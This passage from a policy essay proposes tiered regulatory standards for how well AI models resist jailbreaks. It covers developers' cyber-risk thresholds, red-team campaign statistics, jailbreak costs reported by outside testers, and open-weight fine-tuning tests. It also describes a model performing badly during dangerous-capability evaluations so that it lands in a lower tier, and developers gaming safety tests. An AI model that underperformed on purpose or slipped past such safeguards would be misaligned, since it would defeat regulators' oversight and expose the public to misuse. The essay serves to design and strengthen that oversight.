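| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, automatically |
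| Microsoft | High | Meaningfully help someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI | High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting relevant vulnerabilities |

A model that coaches a moderately skilled hacker could cross Amazon's threshold without crossing Meta's, which requires automation. The Forum concedes that words like "significant" and "meaningful" leave developers to judge how much help is too much, and that this makes companies harder to compare.

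Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer is supposed to add safeguards, but the Frontier Model Forum does not specify how strong they must be. Its report lists types of safeguard without prescribing a combination, and leaves jailbreak prevention out of scope. The Forum says that measuring how well safeguards resist varied and changing attacks is an active area of research. Members' thresholds also focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out well-resourced groups such as state hackers, who the Forum says may be able to do the most harm.

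The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. A tiered rule would need all three.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives tiers a more formal role by calling on developers to define measurable risk tiers for their models, mainly in terms of what the models can do. METR (2025) published a template for developers, drawn mainly from the Code, that includes a section for these tiers, but METR says it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. Since each developer chooses its own tiers, two companies can both follow the Code and still hold similar models to different standards.

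*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal that names no sponsor, would have the US government set the levels. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require certain safeguards, which federal examiners inside the companies would check.

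The developers' policies mostly lack that pairing of hazard and safeguard. The proposal is inspired by the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Biosafety levels are closer to a process grade than to a SIL, because they specify equipment and practices but not a failure rate. This works partly because pathogens, unlike people trying to misuse a language model, don't deliberately look for weaknesses in the safeguards. For language models, the agencies would also have to specify the attacker the safeguards must resist.

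The White House has moved faster on auditors than on standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that frontier developers must hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters. These controls could cover who may approve a release and who may overrule that decision without specifying how long the safeguards must withstand an attack. It also matters whether outsiders can read the standards. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration still had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

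Congress has bolder draft bills. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require a license before release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Either bill could include a tiered standard for misuse resistance, but someone would still have to write that standard.

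### What the tiers might look like

The table below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a proposal from any government or company. Public evidence gives some idea of whether a developer could meet those numbers.

| Tier | Severity of the capability | Attacker to withstand | Effort floor | Process duties | Independent testing | Deadline for response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor harm, or help that is easy to find elsewhere | Curious user | 1 hour of plain requests | Written list of what to block | None; the developer publishes its own results | 30 days to repair |
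| 2 | Serious crime with few victims | Novice using posted jailbreaks | 8 hours and $1,000 of queries | Tier 1, plus regression tests after every update | 30 campaigns (240 hours) | 7 days to repair |
| 3 | Large-scale harm, but only by people with expert skills | Experienced red teamer with automated tools | 40 hours and $15,000 of queries | Tier 2, plus a safety case and an analysis of what the layers share | 30 campaigns (1,200 hours) | 24 hours to restrict access |
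| 4 | Mass casualties, with help that novices can't get elsewhere | Well-funded team of specialists | 400 hours and $150,000 of queries | Tier 3, plus identity checks for the riskiest uses | 30 campaigns (12,000 hours) | 1 hour to restrict access |

Safeguards meet the floor if fewer than 10% of the stated attackers succeed within the stated effort. An attacker succeeds by getting usable help with the harm in that row, in any number of answers. Thirty campaigns with no successes would support the 10% figure with 95% confidence.

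Each tier would apply to one function of one deployed system. A chatbot might need Tier 4 safeguards against biological weapons misuse and Tier 2 safeguards against credit card fraud. Every tier would also need a limit on refusals of legitimate requests.

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail Tier 2 in the domains where FAR.AI broke them, because FAR.AI put the cost of a first universal jailbreak at no more than $581. Tier 3 looks difficult but possible. Anthropic's production-grade classifiers resisted universal jailbreaks for more than the required 1,200 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute has broken a well-defended system in about 7 hours.

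Tier 4 would be stricter than current practice. Testing it would take about six people for a year and up to $4.5 million in queries. That is affordable for a company that spends billions on computing, but a year is a long time when new versions appear every few months. Until a developer had the evidence, it could offer the capability only to verified users.

Even at Tier 3, some attackers would get through, so the deadline matters as much as the floor. Suppose 50 people a year make the full effort and 10% of them succeed. If all five post their technique, and the developer takes two days to notice each post and one day to restrict access, a working jailbreak is available for 15 days a year. Cutting the success rate to 5% would halve that, but noticing each post within half a day would also halve it and might be much cheaper.

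### A narrow jailbreak and a universal one

A prompt might get a model to point out a known bug in one open-source program, a bug that weaker models can also find. This jailbreak would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale and Tier 1 in the illustrative table, so the developer would have 30 days to repair it. A zero-jailbreak rule would instead take the model off the market.

Suppose an outside researcher finds, after 100 hours of work, a technique that gets a model to answer nearly every question about making a biological weapon. Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, but a biological version would presumably rate this technique near the top. In Tier 4, the developer must restrict access within an hour.

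| | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-jailbreak rule | Withdraw the model until no jailbreak exists | Withdraw the model until no jailbreak exists |
| Tiered rule | Repair within 30 days | Restrict access within an hour, then repair and retest |

The two rules require the same action on the first day of the universal jailbreak, but they differ on when the model can return to service, because nobody can show that no jailbreak exists.

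If the model had passed 30 campaigns and the regulator counts the researcher's success as a failed 31st, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 15%, which is too high for a 10% claim. With one failure, that claim needs about 47 campaigns, so the developer would have to run 16 more without another failure. This assumes the earlier campaigns still count after the repair. Counting the researcher's success this way is also harsh, since nobody knows how many outsiders tried and gave up. A regulator might reasonably act quickly on an outside report without including it in the failure rate calculation.

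A narrow jailbreak can still be serious. A technique that works on only one program would matter a great deal if every hospital ran that program and the flaw was new. Anthropic's scale allows discretion to raise the level in such cases. In the tier table, one answer that enables the harm counts as a success, however narrow the technique.

### How developers might game it

A developer who chooses the testers and reports only the best results can pass with poor safeguards. Safeguards that fail in 10% of campaigns have a 4% chance of surviving 30 in a row. If the developer can quietly run the test 20 times with different testers, the chance of at least one perfect result is 58%. The regulator would need to choose the testers, keep the questions secret and require developers to register every test before it starts.

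Developers may find it easier to cheat on a model's tier assignment than on the test for that tier. A model that performs badly when evaluators look for dangerous abilities ends up in a lower tier with weaker requirements. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators often give a model hacking tools to measure the most it can do, but have no standard way of doing this. A developer could therefore supply fewer tools and truthfully report a lower score. The rule could address this by having the testers set up the model themselves, with its safeguards off.

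Deadlines also give developers a reason to delay accepting reports. According to Gleave, developers decide how long to take to update safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. He found only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. A one-hour deadline means very little if the clock starts when the developer accepts a report, so researchers should be able to start the clock by filing the report with a third party.

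Existing proposals set deadlines for reporting incidents to the government rather than for fixing the flaws behind them. A draft US bill, as summarized by Rep. Trahan's office, would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer could meet both deadlines and still leave a jailbreak working for a month.

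### Arguments over the threshold

Tier 4 requires ten times as much testing as Tier 3, so developers would dispute borderline cases, mostly over how much the model helps.

A controlled trial can measure how much a model helps. Some novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model, and others attempt it without. A regulator could define "significant" help as doubling the share who succeed. If 5% succeed without the model, reliably detecting a rise to 10% takes about 430 people in each group. Few developers would run such a trial for every release, and smaller trials would often be inconclusive.

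Comparing the new model with a reference model that experts have already placed in a tier takes less work. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar method, in which evaluators use computing power to decide which models need a closer look, then use benchmarks to check whether those models are materially more capable than the reference. This settles most cases quickly, but any mistake in the reference model's tier carries over to every model compared with it.

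In a close case, the regulator could borrow Anthropic's one-way rule and use the higher tier until the developer produces better evidence. That caution would make the model less useful to legitimate users. Biologists have already lost part of their access to Fable 5 and would probably lose more under a higher tier.

Trials cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists defining harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in regulation. The 10% in the illustrative table reflects a judgement about acceptable risk. A statistician can say how many campaigns it takes to demonstrate that figure, but not whether one success in ten is too many.

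### Attackers who switch models

An attacker needs only one model that is both capable enough and badly protected. If the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* could all give the same help, doubling the effort needed to break Claude Fable 5 would barely hinder attackers, because two of the others each broke for under $300. Extra work on protecting the weakest model would do far more good.

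If only the most capable model can give a novice real help with a pathogen, an attacker gains nothing by switching to a weaker one. A tiered rule should therefore apply to every model with a given capability, and a shared minimum such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is more urgent than a higher top tier.

National rules have limited reach. Struppek and colleagues found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in 98% to 100% of attempts across every domain they tested. A US regulator could keep such a model out of American products, but an attacker could still use it from abroad.

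An August 2025 version of the template from METR (2025) drops certain duties to protect a model's weights from theft when a more capable open-weight model is available. As in the Log4Shell example, guarding what anyone can already get does little good. But a competitor's weakness should lower the standard for other models only if it is permanent. A company can repair a hosted model quickly, so a regulator should ignore that model's weakness when setting the tier. Nobody can take back an open-weight model, and once a weak one is available, strict refusals in other models mostly burden honest users.

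### Models that anyone can download

Most of the illustrative table doesn't work for open-weight models. A floor of 400 hours is no use if someone can remove the safeguards in an afternoon. The developer also can't restrict access to a downloaded copy within an hour.

The capability column still applies if testers measure the model after someone has tried to make it as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and separately on hacking challenges. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3 model, which was below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk.

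A tiered rule could therefore allow developers to publish a model's weights if the worst version that testers can produce stays in Tier 1. The rule would need some margin, because people will keep finding better ways to train the model after its release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps it wants the government to fill.

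A tiered rule would keep the weights of the most capable models private for as long as those models posed serious risks. Researchers who study how models work and companies that can't send their data to outside servers would lose a good deal. A developer could avoid some of these losses by removing dangerous biology from the training data, but testers would then have to try training the model on that material, since an attacker with the weights could do the same.
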